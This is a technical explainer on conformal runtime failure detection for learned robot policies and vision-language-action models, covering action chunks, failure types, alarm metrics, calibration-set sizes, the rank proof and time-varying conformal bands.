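# Conformal runtime failure detection for learned robot policies and vision-language-action models

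## Learned robot policies, their failures and runtime monitors

Runtime failure detection means recognising that a robot's attempt at a task is going wrong while the robot is still working. It is needed more now that robots learn their behaviour from data, because engineers do not write the rules these robots follow and cannot list in advance all the ways they may fail. A runtime failure detector, or monitor, computes a score at every step and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that sets the threshold from past attempts, so the user can choose in advance how often the alarm may interrupt an attempt that would have succeeded.

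A robot's policy is the program that controls it, here a learned model that maps camera images, the state of the robot's joints and sometimes a written instruction to actions. The policies discussed here learn mainly by imitation. A human operator steers the robot through a task, a computer records each image with the operator's command at that moment, and a neural network trains on these pairs until it gives similar commands for similar images. This method needs no formal statement of the goal, which is convenient but leaves the policy without a built-in measure of whether it is succeeding. The demonstrations are also mostly successes. When a small error takes the robot into a position that no operator recorded, its predictions become less reliable with each step. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, lists these compounding errors and the open-ended variety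 of real surroundings among the things that undermine learned policies in use.

### One task, sixteen actions at a time

Suppose a robot arm has to pick up a square ring from a table and lower it onto a peg. Its policy predicts an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions, instead of one action at a time. The robot executes the first part of the chunk, and then the policy predicts a new one from fresh images. The number of predicted actions is usually written H, and the number executed H′.

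*MolmoB0T* (2026) describes policies trained entirely in simulation that predict H = 16 actions at a time and carry out the first H′ = 8, on an arm that takes 15 actions a second. On that schedule, the policy for the ring plans about 1.07 seconds ahead and replans every 0.53 seconds. At step 0 it predicts actions 0 to 15, and the arm carries out actions 0 to 7. At step 8 it predicts actions 8 to 23. Actions 8 to 15 have then been predicted twice, and some detectors compare the two predictions. A twenty-second attempt has 300 steps but only 38 predictions.

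*Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of the field, credits action chunks with reducing compounding error. But chunks can also delay failure detection. If the ring slips out of the gripper just after a prediction, the arm makes up to eight more movements before the policy receives an image of the empty gripper, and a detector that computes its score only at predictions gets no new input until then.

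### How a policy produces a chunk

Three methods recur, and the choice among them decides which signals a detector can use.

To train a diffusion policy, the learning algorithm adds random noise to a demonstrated chunk, and the network learns to predict that noise from the noisy chunk and the current observation. At run time, the policy starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise over a series of steps until a usable chunk remains. Different starting noise can lead to a different chunk, which is useful because operators do the same task in different ways. If half of them approached the ring from the left and half from the right, a network that predicted the average would send the gripper down the middle, whereas a diffusion policy samples one approach or the other. Two sampled chunks can therefore differ even when nothing is wrong.

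Flow matching replaces denoising with a learned velocity. The algorithm draws a noise sample and a demonstrated action chunk and picks a point on the straight line between them, (1 − u) × noise + u × chunk, with u between 0 and 1. It then trains the network to output the velocity at that point, chunk − noise. To act, the policy starts at a fresh noise sample and follows the predicted velocity from u = 0 to u = 1. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes flow matching as faster at run time than diffusion, with success rates as good or better.

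Autoregressive policies generate actions the way language models generate text. They divide the range of each action dimension into bins, treat each bin as a word (a token), and output the tokens one at a time, each conditioned on the previous ones. They also compute a probability for each token, which diffusion and flow-matching policies do not directly provide for their actions.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large policy that starts from a pretrained vision-language model and follows written instructions on many tasks. VLAs produce actions in different ways. OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, was trained on 970,000 robot episodes and outputs bin tokens. In its original form, it predicts one action at a time rather than a chunk. The model pi-0, from the company Physical Intelligence, adds a flow-matching module to a vision-language model and was trained on about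 10,000 hours of robot data. Its variant pi-0-FAST is autoregressive. It compresses each chunk with the discrete cosine transform, which is also used to compress photographs, and outputs the result as a shorter string of tokens. Their successor, pi-0.5, uses flow matching again. By contrast, the original real-robot diffusion policies each learned a single task from about 90 to 210 demonstrations.

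### Test beds and current success rates

Most of the evidence on failure detection comes from four test beds. Robomimic is a set of single simulated tasks with human demonstrations, including the ring-and-peg task. LIBERO is a simulated benchmark for policies that follow instructions, and its hardest suite, LIBERO-10, has ten long tasks. SimplerEnv simulates two real robot set-ups and is designed so that results in simulation track results on the real robots. DROID is both a large dataset of real demonstrations and the standard robot set-up that goes with it. The set-up has a seven-jointed Franka arm with a two-fingered gripper, one camera on the wrist and one beside the table.

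How often VLAs fail depends heavily on how familiar the task is. Kadam and Parsa report that several models now score 97% or more on LIBERO. They also report that OpenVLA and pi-0, which both score above 90% on the standard benchmark, fall to 0% when the objects are moved slightly from their training positions.

*SAFE* (2025), which introduced a failure detector for VLAs, is the source of an often-repeated success rate of 30 to 60% on instructions a model has not seen before, based on evaluations from that year and earlier. Newer tests are mostly harder. In *RoboLab*, Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) ran policies trained on real DROID data in a realistic simulator, on 120 tasks with ten episodes each. Pi-0.5 succeeded in 28.0% of episodes, pi-0-FAST in 15.5% and pi-0 in 5.0%. In *MolmoB0T*, pi-0.5 succeeded in 39.2% of 120 pick-and-place trials on a real arm. *Systematically Exploring the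 Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) reports that pi-0.5 succeeded in 18 of 50 attempts (36%) on ten of the RoboLab tasks.

A fair current estimate of pi-0.5's success rate on unfamiliar tabletop tasks is therefore between 25% and 40%, though it can be far lower in some simulators. In *MESA* (2026), the same model completed 1.77% of intermediate subtasks. Other models have done much better. MolmoBot, trained on far more simulated data, reached 79.2% in the real pick-and-place trials, and the general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra, controlling the arm directly, succeeded in 49 of the same 50 RoboLab attempts. Speed may be an obstacle to using general-purpose models this way. When a related model, GPT-6.1-Sol, controlled two arms in *MESA*, its computation took a median of 13 times as long as the robot's motion.

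### The ways one task can fail

Xu and colleagues show six failures of a single trained policy on the ring task. The ring slipped out of the gripper early in one episode and late in another, and in a third the gripper never picked it up. In the other three, the ring ended up on the peg at various tilts. Even on this simple task, the failures differ in what happened and at which step.

Some failures are in the arm's motion itself rather than in a visible event such as a dropped ring. The arm may jitter because successive action chunks point in conflicting directions, which Xu and colleagues found to be frequent in conditions unlike the training data. It may also stop above the table and stay there because the policy keeps predicting nearly the same position.

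Suppose a round ring lies beside the square one. The policy may pick up the round ring instead and place it on the peg so smoothly that neither the motion nor the images look abnormal. Yang and colleagues recorded errors of this kind, including one in which a robot put an orange into a bin when the instruction concerned other objects.

Agia sorts failures into erratic ones, such as jitter, and failures of progress, such as stalling, drifting away and confidently placing an object in the wrong spot. The distinction is useful because the two groups allow different reaction times. An erratic arm can knock things over within a second, whereas a stalled arm usually does no harm but has to be watched for a while before the stall is recognizable. One score seems unlikely to serve equally well for both groups.

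### What a label for the whole episode hides

To train or test a detector, researchers need to know which episodes failed, but they usually have only one label per episode (also called a rollout). *SAFE* labels each episode 1 for failure or 0 for success and doesn't mark the step at which things began to go wrong. In one of its examples, the robot proceeds normally until it drops a pot midway, but the failure label covers the whole episode, including the good work before the drop. Failed episodes can contain a lot of good work. On the most complex RoboLab tasks, those of pi-0.5 still earned on average 0.35 of the full score for intermediate milestones.

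An alarm in the first second of an episode whose trouble began in the twelfth second therefore counts as a correct detection, even if it was right by luck. Success labels can cause the opposite error, making a useful alarm count as false. In the episode with the orange, the robot also dropped a milk jug short of the bin but still finished the task. An alarm at the moment of the wrong grasp would count as false, although a person standing by might well have welcomed it.

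Whether an episode is labeled a success can depend on when the goal condition is checked. *MolmoB0T* reports two success rates for a version of pi-0.5 fine-tuned on its simulated data, on the task of placing one object next to another. The rate is 28.4% if the condition has to hold at one or more steps of the episode and 14.7% if it has to hold at the last step, so about half of the episodes that met the condition at some point no longer met it at the end.

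### Score, threshold and response

A runtime monitor has three parts, which a designer can change independently.

The failure score sₜ is a number computed at step t from information available up to that step, and it should be higher when the episode is likely to fail. Its inputs may include camera images, predicted actions or the policy's internal activations. Xu and colleagues require a score that needs no examples of failure, can be computed fast enough while the robot moves, and separates failed from successful episodes. Detectors such as SAFE do not meet the first requirement because they are trained on labelled failures.

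The monitor raises an alarm the first time the score sₜ exceeds the threshold δₜ. The threshold may be constant or vary over the episode, since a score that is normal while the gripper closes on the ring may be abnormal while the arm is still moving towards it. In FAIL-Detect, Xu and colleagues design the score separately from the threshold, which let them compare eight scores fairly under the same kind of conformal threshold.

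The response is what the robot does after an alarm, such as stopping, backing up and trying again, or handing control to a person. Papers on detection often leave it out of their experiments. In the formulation of *SAFE*, for example, either the robot aborts the task or a human takes over. But the response affects how much a false alarm disrupts the work, since calling an operator from another room is more disruptive than pausing for two seconds.

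### Counting right and wrong alarms

Suppose that the ring policy runs for 100 episodes, of which 70 succeed and 30 fail, and that a monitor produces these counts:

| | Alarm at some step | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed episodes | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Successful episodes | 7 | 63 | 70 |

The false-alarm rate is the share of successful episodes with an alarm at any step, here 7 of 70, or 10%. Even one brief crossing of the threshold makes a successful episode count as a false alarm. The miss rate is the share of failed episodes with no alarm, here 6 of 30, or 20%.

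Plain accuracy would be 87%, because the monitor classified 24 + 63 of the 100 episodes correctly. This measure can make a useless monitor look good, since one that never raised an alarm would still score 70%. Researchers therefore often report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged. Balanced accuracy is (80% + 90%) / 2 = 85% in the example, and 50% for a monitor that never raises an alarm.

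All of these figures depend on the threshold. ROC-AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failed episode has a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, with ties counting half. The table's episodes form 30 × 70 = 2,100 such pairs, and if the failed episode scores higher in 1,890 of them, the ROC-AUC is 0.90. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. The calculation needs one number per episode, such as the highest score reached. Choosing that number takes care because failed episodes tend to run until the time limit while successful ones stop early, so even a score that only counted steps would have a high ROC-AUC.

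None of these measures gives the fraction of alarms that are real, because that also depends on how often the policy fails. In the table, 24 of 31 alarms (77%) are real. With the same false-alarm and miss rates, about 95% of alarms would be real for a policy that succeeds in 28% of episodes, as pi-0.5 did on RoboLab. For a policy that succeeds in 95% of episodes, about 30% would be real, because in a thousand episodes the monitor would catch 40 of the 50 failures and interrupt 95 of the 950 successes.

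## The false-alarm guarantee for a whole episode

Since a single crossing is enough for a false alarm, a useful guarantee has to cover every step of an episode at once. For a failure score sₜ, a threshold δ and an accepted false-alarm rate α, it reads:

P(sₜ > δ at some step t of a new successful episode) ≤ α

Split conformal prediction provides this bound by sorting scores from past episodes. Statisticians mostly use it to put error margins around predictions. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) traces the method to a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and coauthors and proves that it works for any model and any distribution of the data. A failure detector needs only the method's core result, a limit on how often a new score exceeds a threshold computed from old ones.

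### From calibration episodes to a threshold

The user first fixes the policy and the score, then collects n successful episodes as a calibration set. The simplest detector follows in four steps:

1. Compute the score at every step of each calibration episode and keep only the highest value, Mᵢ = maxₜ sₜ.
2. Sort the n maxima from smallest to largest.
3. Compute the rank k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
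4. Take the k-th smallest maximum, M₍ₖ₎, as the threshold δ for every step of every new episode.

In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) used this recipe for a detector called FoMo-FD on four surgical tasks, including picking up a needle and pulling back tissue. They calibrated each task with n = 19 successful episodes at α = 0.05. The rank is ⌈20 × 0.95⌉ = 19, so the threshold is the largest of the 19 maxima, and the alarm goes off when the score exceeds every value it reached in those episodes. With more episodes, the threshold can be lower than the largest maximum. For n = 50 and α = 0.1, the rank is ⌈45.9⌉ = 46, so four calibration episodes have maxima above the threshold.

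Thresholds that vary over the episode can follow the score more closely, but a constant one is easier to prove things about.

### The rank proof

Let Mₙ₊₁ be the maximum score of a new successful episode, and assume for the moment that no two of the n + 1 maxima are equal. Assume also that the n + 1 episodes are exchangeable, which means that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Each episode is then equally likely to have any given rank, so the rank of Mₙ₊₁ among the n + 1 maxima is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to n + 1.

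An alarm at some step of the new episode means that Mₙ₊₁ > M₍ₖ₎. At least k of the calibration maxima then lie below Mₙ₊₁, so its rank is k + 1 or higher. There are n + 1 − k such ranks, each with probability 1/(n + 1), and therefore

P(alarm) = (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where the inequality holds because k is at least (n + 1)(1 − α). In the case of 19 episodes, the new episode triggers an alarm only if it has the highest maximum of all twenty. The probability of that is 1/20, exactly the 5% that the user asked for.

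Ties between episodes' maximum scores can only make alarms rarer. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the false-alarm probability falls short of α by at most 1/(n + 1) plus the probability that the new score ties with a calibration score. Ties are a practical problem for scores with an upper limit. If a detector outputs a probability of failure and that output reaches 1.00 in enough calibration episodes, the threshold becomes 1.00, no score can exceed it, and the detector never raises an alarm.

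The rank includes the "+ 1" because the new episode is ranked together with the n calibration episodes. Leaving it out matters most when the calibration set is small. With 20 episodes and α = 0.05, the plain 95% quantile is the 19th of the 20 maxima, and the false-alarm probability is 2/21, or 9.5%. The conformal rank is 20, which gives 1/21, or 4.8%. With 100 episodes, leaving out the "+ 1" raises the false-alarm probability by only about one percentage point. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, describe their threshold as the plain 1 − α quantile, and they average it over 32 random halves of their held-out successful episodes. Averaging makes the threshold depend less on one particular split, but the rank proof applies only to a single threshold at a fixed rank.

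The proof also holds regardless of what the score measures. A random number drawn at every step would satisfy the bound as well as any carefully designed score, so the bound alone is no reason to expect the detector to catch failures.

The guarantee also applies to only one score and one threshold at a time. Huang and colleagues calibrate a wrist camera and a fixed camera separately, each with a 5% false-alarm limit. If the robot stops when either camera's score crosses its threshold, the guaranteed limit is the sum, 10%. In their tests, the combination raised false alarms in 2.5% of successful episodes. A user who wants a 5% limit for the pair can calibrate each camera at 2.5%, which requires more calibration episodes.

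### The minimum number of calibration episodes

The rank k must not exceed n, or there is no k-th smallest maximum to use. This requires (n + 1)(1 − α) ≤ n, which rearranges to

n ≥ 1/α − 1.

A user therefore needs at least 9 successful episodes for α = 10%, 19 for 5% and 99 for 1%. With only ten episodes and α = 5%, the rank is ⌈10.45⌉ = 11, which exceeds the number of episodes, so the threshold is set to infinity by convention. The guarantee still holds because the detector then never raises an alarm.

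The conformal p-value gives another way to see the limit. It is the share of the n + 1 maxima, counting the new one, that are at least as high as the new one:

p = (1 + number of calibration maxima ≥ Mₙ₊₁)/(n + 1)

Raising an alarm when p ≤ α is the same rule as comparing the score with M₍ₖ₎. But p cannot be smaller than 1/(n + 1). With 19 episodes that minimum is 5%, and a score barely higher than all the others gets the same p-value as one a thousand times higher.

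These counts are of successes, which a policy that needs a monitor may produce slowly. The needle-picking policy of Huang and colleagues succeeded in 10 of 20 undisturbed attempts, so 19 successes would take about 38 attempts. At the 28% success rate of pi-0.5 on the RoboLab tasks, 19 successes would take about 68 attempts, and the 99 needed for α = 1% would take about 350. Someone also has to verify each success.

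### What holds for one fixed calibration set

The probability in the rank proof covers the random draws of both the calibration set and the new episode, so it is the false-alarm rate averaged over all the calibration sets a user might have collected. Statisticians call such a guarantee marginal. But a user collects one calibration set and may keep the resulting threshold for months. With that threshold fixed, the robot's long-run false-alarm rate can be above or below α.

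For 19 episodes, α = 5% and a continuous score, the spread is easy to compute if the episodes are independent draws from the same distribution, which is a slightly stronger assumption than exchangeability. The realised false-alarm rate is above 10% if the threshold is below the level that the maximum score exceeds in exactly 10% of successful episodes. This happens when all 19 calibration maxima are below that level. Each is below it with probability 0.9, so all 19 are with probability 0.9¹⁹, or about 13.5%. Roughly one user in seven would therefore get more than twice the false-alarm rate they chose, even if they calibrated correctly.

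Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give the general distribution of the realised false-alarm rate for a fixed calibration set, which they credit to Vladimir Vovk. Let l = ⌊(n + 1)α⌋, which is (n + 1)α rounded down. The share of successful episodes without an alarm follows a Beta(n + 1 − l, l) distribution, and the realised false-alarm rate is one minus that share. For n = 19 and α = 0.05, l is 1, the distribution is Beta(19, 1), and the probability that the realised rate exceeds x is (1 − x)¹⁹. The rate has a median of 3.6%, but it is above 5% with probability 38% and above 15% with probability 4.6%. Most users thus get fewer false alarms than they agreed to, and a minority get many more. Users need fresh successful episodes to tell which group they are in, because they can't tell from the calibration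 set.

A user may prefer a guarantee for the one calibration set that they have, for instance 95% confidence that the realised rate is no higher than α. If the threshold stays at the largest maximum, the requirement is (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, and the number of episodes roughly triples:

| Accepted false-alarm rate α | Successful episodes for the marginal guarantee | Successful episodes for 95% confidence in one calibration set |
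|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |

The stronger guarantee also makes the detector less sensitive. The largest of 59 maxima is usually higher than the largest of 19, so the detector is more likely to miss failures with moderately high scores. The average false-alarm rate drops from 5% to 1/60, or 1.7%. With 93 or more episodes, the threshold can be a little lower, because the second-largest maximum also meets the 95% requirement for α = 5%.

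Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 calibration points for most purposes, which at α = 10% typically keeps the realised rate between 8% and 12%. That is a modest number of labelled photographs, but for a robot whose episodes last twenty seconds it means more than five and a half hours of successful motion, not counting failures and the time to reset the table. Few robotics groups are likely to collect this much for every task, so small calibration sets, and the wider spread in realised rates that they produce, are hard to avoid in practice.

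The results of Huang and colleagues show how noisy false-alarm rates are at this scale. They calibrated 14 detectors on 19 episodes per task and tested them on 20 further successes per task. The detectors used several scores, most of them applied to each of the two cameras. Overall, 24 of 1,120 checks were false alarms, or 2.1%, which is below the 5% limit, although the detectors shared the same episodes and so are not independent tests. Of the 56 combinations of detector and task, 38 produced no false alarms, but one detector, which scored the error of a model's image predictions, raised an alarm in 4 of 20 successful tissue retractions.

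That 20% can occur by chance even when the guarantee holds. Four or more false alarms in 20 test episodes require the four highest maxima of the 39 episodes to fall in the test group. Under exchangeability, this has a probability of (20 × 19 × 18 × 17)/(39 × 38 × 37 × 36), or 5.9%, so one such result among 56 is unremarkable. Chance variation also makes FoMo-FD's 2.5% rate with the wrist camera (2 of 80 successes) weak evidence that its true rate is below 5%. When Huang and colleagues retrained its model from four random starting points, the rate averaged 4.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points.

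Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) make the same point in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* about their detector STAC, which compares successive predictions of a diffusion policy. STAC's false-alarm rate did not exactly satisfy the bound in their experiments. They explain that the bound holds on average over many calibration sets, and that they could run only a few repetitions.

### Exchangeable episodes and correlated steps

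The steps within an episode are not exchangeable. The arm approaches the ring before it grasps it, and an unusual camera image at one step tends to be followed by another at the next. The proof still holds because it uses only one number per episode, the maximum score over its steps. Only the episodes have to be exchangeable, however strongly the steps within them depend on one another.

Suppose instead that a user pooled the individual scores from all calibration episodes and set the threshold so that 5% of them exceeded it. A twenty-second episode of the ring policy has 38 predictions, each with its own score. If these scores were independent, 1 − 0.95³⁸, or about 86%, of successful episodes would trigger an alarm. If all 38 scores in an episode rose and fell together, the figure could be as low as 5%. With real scores, the false-alarm rate would be somewhere between these two figures,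 at a value unknown to the user.

Agia and colleagues avoid the problem by calibrating on the last value of STAC's score. STAC adds up the differences between successive predictions, none of which can be negative, so the score never decreases and its last value is also its maximum. The same rank argument therefore applies.

Independent episodes drawn under the same conditions are exchangeable, but exchangeable episodes need not be independent. If a researcher records 39 successes and picks 19 of them at random for calibration, the random choice makes those 19 exchangeable with the remaining 20, even if the camera slipped halfway through the recording. Random splits are therefore a good test of whether the calibration code is correct, but a poor test of whether later episodes will resemble the recorded ones.

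The assumption is most fragile in use, because the new episode always comes last. If a gripper pad wears down and the score increases from one episode to the next, the newest episode is the most likely to have the highest maximum, and the false-alarm rate rises above α. Ward and colleagues say the guarantee does not strictly hold after deployment because hardware wears, sensors drift, and the surroundings and operator behaviour change. They suggest recalibrating during long deployments. Moving the detector to another task violates the assumption more severely.

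The user can also break exchangeability. Discarding successes that look untidy from the calibration set removes the high maximum scores, so the threshold is too low for later untidy successes. Extending the time limit after calibration allows longer successful episodes, which have more steps at which the score can peak.

### Separate data for training and calibration

Many failure scores come from a model trained on successful episodes. Reusing those episodes for calibration would save robot time but invalidate the proof. For example, a score might measure the distance from the current camera image to the nearest image in the training data. Every image in a training episode is itself in the training data, so the distance is zero at every step. A threshold computed from those episodes would be zero, and practically every new episode would trigger an alarm. A neural network that has partly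 memorised its training episodes causes a milder version of this problem. Its scores on those episodes are too low, so the threshold is too low and the false-alarm rate is higher than the guarantee allows.

Split conformal prediction trains the score on one part of the data and calibrates it on another. Angelopoulos and colleagues state the exact condition, which is that the calibration episodes and the new episode must be exchangeable given the training data. Given that data, the score is a fixed function, so its maxima over exchangeable episodes are also exchangeable. The condition covers every choice that shapes the score. Ward and colleagues, for example, smooth their scores over a window of 50 steps before taking the maximum. If someone tries several window lengths and keeps the one that gives the lowest threshold on the calibration episodes, they have used those episodes as training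 data.

Calibrating on held-out human demonstrations keeps the calibration data separate from the training data but breaks exchangeability, because a person steering the arm moves differently from the policy. Huang and colleagues trained their model on demonstrations and calibrated it on successful episodes of the policy. Depending on the task and camera, the median of the maximum scores was 2.2% to 8.4% lower for the policy than for held-out demonstrations, and the interquartile range was up to 61% narrower. A threshold from demonstrations would probably have been too high for their policies, giving fewer false alarms than allowed and more missed failures. Retraining the policy causes the same problem, because the old calibration episodes then come from a policy the robot no longer runs.

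## Thresholds that change during an episode

A constant threshold has to be at least as high as the peak score of nearly every successful episode, whenever that peak occurs. Most failure scores change during an episode, however. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) found in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* that their scores varied considerably within each episode and were often lowest at the first step. This is probably partly because episodes start from similar positions, which the demonstrations cover well, whereas later positions depend on what the arm has already done. Suppose the score normally peaks while the arm is putting a ring onto a peg. A constant threshold is at least that high from the first step, so if the gripper misses the ring early on, the alarm goes off only if the score climbs as high as it does in a normal insertion.

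Some scores can only increase during an episode. One version of the detector in *SAFE*, for example, computes a number between 0 and 1 at each prediction and uses the running total as its score. Suppose each of the 100 predictions in a successful episode adds about 0.1. The score ends near 10, so a constant threshold has to be at least that high to avoid a false alarm. An episode that goes wrong from the start and adds 0.3 at each prediction doesn't pass 10 until the 34th. A normal episode has a score of about 3.4 at that point, so a threshold that rose with the normal score could have triggered the alarm much sooner.

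### The functional conformal band

A functional conformal band follows the normal course of the score and still limits false alarms over the whole episode. Diquigiovanni, Fontana and Vantini (2021), in *The Importance of Being a Band*, developed it for data in which each observation is a curve, such as a score plotted over an episode. Their band has an upper and a lower edge, of which a failure detector needs only the upper one. With a set of successful calibration episodes, the algorithm is as follows:

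1. Split the episodes at random into part A and part B.
2. Average the scores of part A at every step t. This gives the mean curve μₜ.
3. Compute a width curve wₜ, also from part A. It has to be positive at every step and is usually larger where normal scores vary more.
4. For each episode in part B, compute the largest standardised excess over the mean, D = maxₜ (sₜ − μₜ)/wₜ.
5. Sort the values of D and take the k-th smallest, q, where k = ⌈(m + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and m is the number of episodes in part B.
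6. Use δₜ = μₜ + q·wₜ as the threshold at step t.

The rank proof for a constant threshold also works here if D replaces the maximum score. Part A fixes the curves μₜ and wₜ, so the same rule reduces each episode in part B and each new episode to a single number, D. A new episode's score exceeds δₜ at some step exactly when its D exceeds q. If the new episode is exchangeable with those in part B, at most a fraction α of successful episodes exceed the threshold. A constant threshold is the special case in which μₜ = 0 and wₜ = 1 at every step.

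The band requires more successful episodes than a constant threshold. At α = 5%, a finite threshold still requires at least 19 successes in part B, and the successes in part A don't count towards that minimum.

### A worked example with three steps

Take episodes of only three steps, α = 20%, three episodes in part A and four in part B. The scores in part A are (1, 3, 10), (2, 5, 6) and (3, 7, 14), so the mean curve is (2, 5, 10). Let the width at each step be the largest distance of any of the three scores from the mean, which gives (1, 2, 4). Part B then looks like this:

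| Episode in part B | Scores | Standardised excess at each step | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 6, 12 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 3, 5, 8 | 1, 0, −0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 1, 8, 11 | −1, 1.5, 0.25 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2, 4, 15 | 0, −0.5, 1.25 | 1.25 |

The rank is ⌈5 × 0.8⌉ = 4, so q is the largest D, which is 1.5. This gives a threshold of (3.5, 8, 16). A constant threshold can use all seven episodes. Its rank is ⌈8 × 0.8⌉ = 7, so the threshold is the largest of the seven maxima, which is 15.

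Suppose a new episode has the scores (5, 9, 13). The band triggers an alarm at the first step because 5 is above 3.5, but the constant threshold never triggers one. At the third step, the band is higher than the constant threshold, so an episode with the scores (2, 5, 15.5) crosses the constant threshold there but stays inside the band. Both thresholds keep the false-alarm rate at or below 20%, but they make the detector sensitive at different points in the episode.

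### Choosing the width curve

The guarantee holds for any width curve computed from part A alone. Diquigiovanni and colleagues therefore choose a width curve by how narrow a band it produces on average. Only the shape of the curve matters, because doubling its value at every step halves q and leaves the threshold unchanged.

In FAIL-Detect, Xu and colleagues use two width curves. The first is 1/T at every step, where T is the number of steps, so the threshold is the mean curve moved up by a fixed amount. The second is the largest distance from the mean at each step among the episodes in part A, leaving out those with the most extreme deviations. How many they leave out depends on α. *Conformal Prediction Bands for Multivariate Functional Data* (2021) extends width curves of this kind to several scores at once and recommends them for data whose deviations follow no standard pattern.

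Estimating the second curve takes a fair number of episodes. At α = 5%, the rule excludes no episodes if part A has fewer than 19, so one untidy success can set the width. In simulation, Xu and colleagues had between 224 and 296 successes in part A for their flow-matching policies. On real robots they had fewer than ten, and they used the constant width in six of the eight settings.

Part B was small on the real robots too, with 12 to 18 episodes in five of the eight settings, which is too few for α = 5%. Xu and colleagues take the plain 95% quantile of D, which is finite for any number of episodes. But with 12 episodes, even using the largest value of D as the threshold guarantees only a false-alarm rate of at most 1/13, or 7.7%. They found that varying α between 1% and 10% had little effect on the real robots, because the quantile hardly changes with so few episodes.

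The formula for D in the appendix of Xu and colleagues has the wrong sign for an upper threshold, because it subtracts the score from the mean and so measures how far the score falls below normal. Römer and colleagues use the absolute deviation, which counts low scores as well as high ones, and then keep only the upper edge of the band. This preserves the guarantee, but a successful episode with an unusually low score at one step can widen the band and make the detector less sensitive for no benefit.

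### A separate quantile at every step

A simpler time-varying threshold is the 95% quantile of the calibration scores at each step. It follows the normal course of the score, needs no mean or width curve, and is usually lower than a band. But like a threshold from pooled scores, it gives no guarantee on the false-alarm rate over a whole episode. If the scores at 50 steps were independent, 92% of successful episodes would trigger an alarm. Correlation between steps lowers this figure by an unknown amount.

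A stricter limit at each step would restore the guarantee however the steps are correlated. With 50 steps and a 5% limit for the episode, each step gets a limit of 0.1%, so the probability of at least one crossing is at most 5%. But a conformal quantile at 0.1% requires at least 999 successful episodes. The band achieves the same 5% limit with 19 episodes in part B and a few more in part A, because it uses each episode's largest excess instead of treating the steps separately.

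### Three threshold types in FIPER

Römer and colleagues compared the band, the constant threshold and the per-step threshold in FIPER, a detector for diffusion and flow-matching policies. FIPER computes one score for unfamiliar observations and one for the spread of sampled actions, and raises an alarm only when both exceed their thresholds at the same step.

Their Proposition 1 shows that the probability of an alarm at any step of a new successful episode is at most α, provided that the thresholds are constant or come from a band. Each score can use the full α because an alarm requires both scores to cross their thresholds, so alarms cannot be more frequent than crossings of either score alone.

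The comparison covered three simulated and two real tasks. Römer and colleagues averaged the results over ten nominal levels from 90% to 99% (α from 10% to 1%). Detection time is a fraction of the maximum episode length and covers only the failures that FIPER flagged.

| Threshold type | Share of failures flagged | Share of successes left alone | Balanced accuracy | Detection time | Timestep-wise accuracy |
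|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Constant | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Per-step quantile | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.65 |

Römer and colleagues' main measure is timestep-wise accuracy. It resembles balanced accuracy, but a flagged failure earns one minus its detection time instead of a full point, so earlier alarms score higher. The per-step threshold scores highest on this measure, and they use it for FIPER's main results, in which FIPER interrupted 35% of successful episodes. It is also the only threshold type that Proposition 1 does not cover. The band has the same balanced accuracy, so the per-step threshold scores higher only because its alarms come earlier.

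Römer and colleagues chose each detector's threshold type by this headline measure, which requires failed episodes, so a user who has only successful ones could not choose the same way. Of the seven detectors in their main comparison, four did best with a constant threshold, three with the per-step threshold, and none with the band.

FIPER can use the per-step threshold mainly because it raises an alarm only when both scores cross their thresholds. When Römer and colleagues let either score trigger the alarm, only 5% of successful episodes raised no alarm under the per-step threshold, compared with 18% under the band and 43% under the constant threshold.

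Even with the thresholds that Proposition 1 covers, FIPER interrupted 16% of successful episodes with the band and 13% with the constant threshold, while α averaged only 5.5% over the ten levels. Römer and colleagues point out that the proposition applies only to successes under the calibration conditions. Most of their test episodes had altered conditions, such as blocks of a different size.

FIPER also trains the neural network behind its score for unfamiliar observations on the same successful episodes it uses for calibration. The paper acknowledges that its proposition strictly requires separate sets, but reports that sharing the episodes worked well in its experiments. Such sharing tends to make the threshold too low. Requiring both scores to cross their thresholds limits the effect on false alarms, because a valid threshold on the action score alone would be enough to bound them, and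 that score uses no trained detector. However, the action score is not completely separate from the calibration episodes either, since its bin sizes depend on the range of actions in them.

Another problem is that Römer and colleagues had only ten calibration episodes for each of the two real tasks, folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair under a table. Ten are enough for a constant threshold at the 90% level, but the conformal threshold would be infinite at the nine higher levels.

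The band has a weaker guarantee because it splits the ten episodes. If five are in part B, even the largest D guarantees only that the false-alarm rate is at most 1/6, or 17%. The band formula in the paper's appendix uses the plain quantile without the "+ 1", so it still gives a finite threshold at a nominal 99%. The simulated tasks had 50 calibration episodes each, which is also too few for the 99% level.

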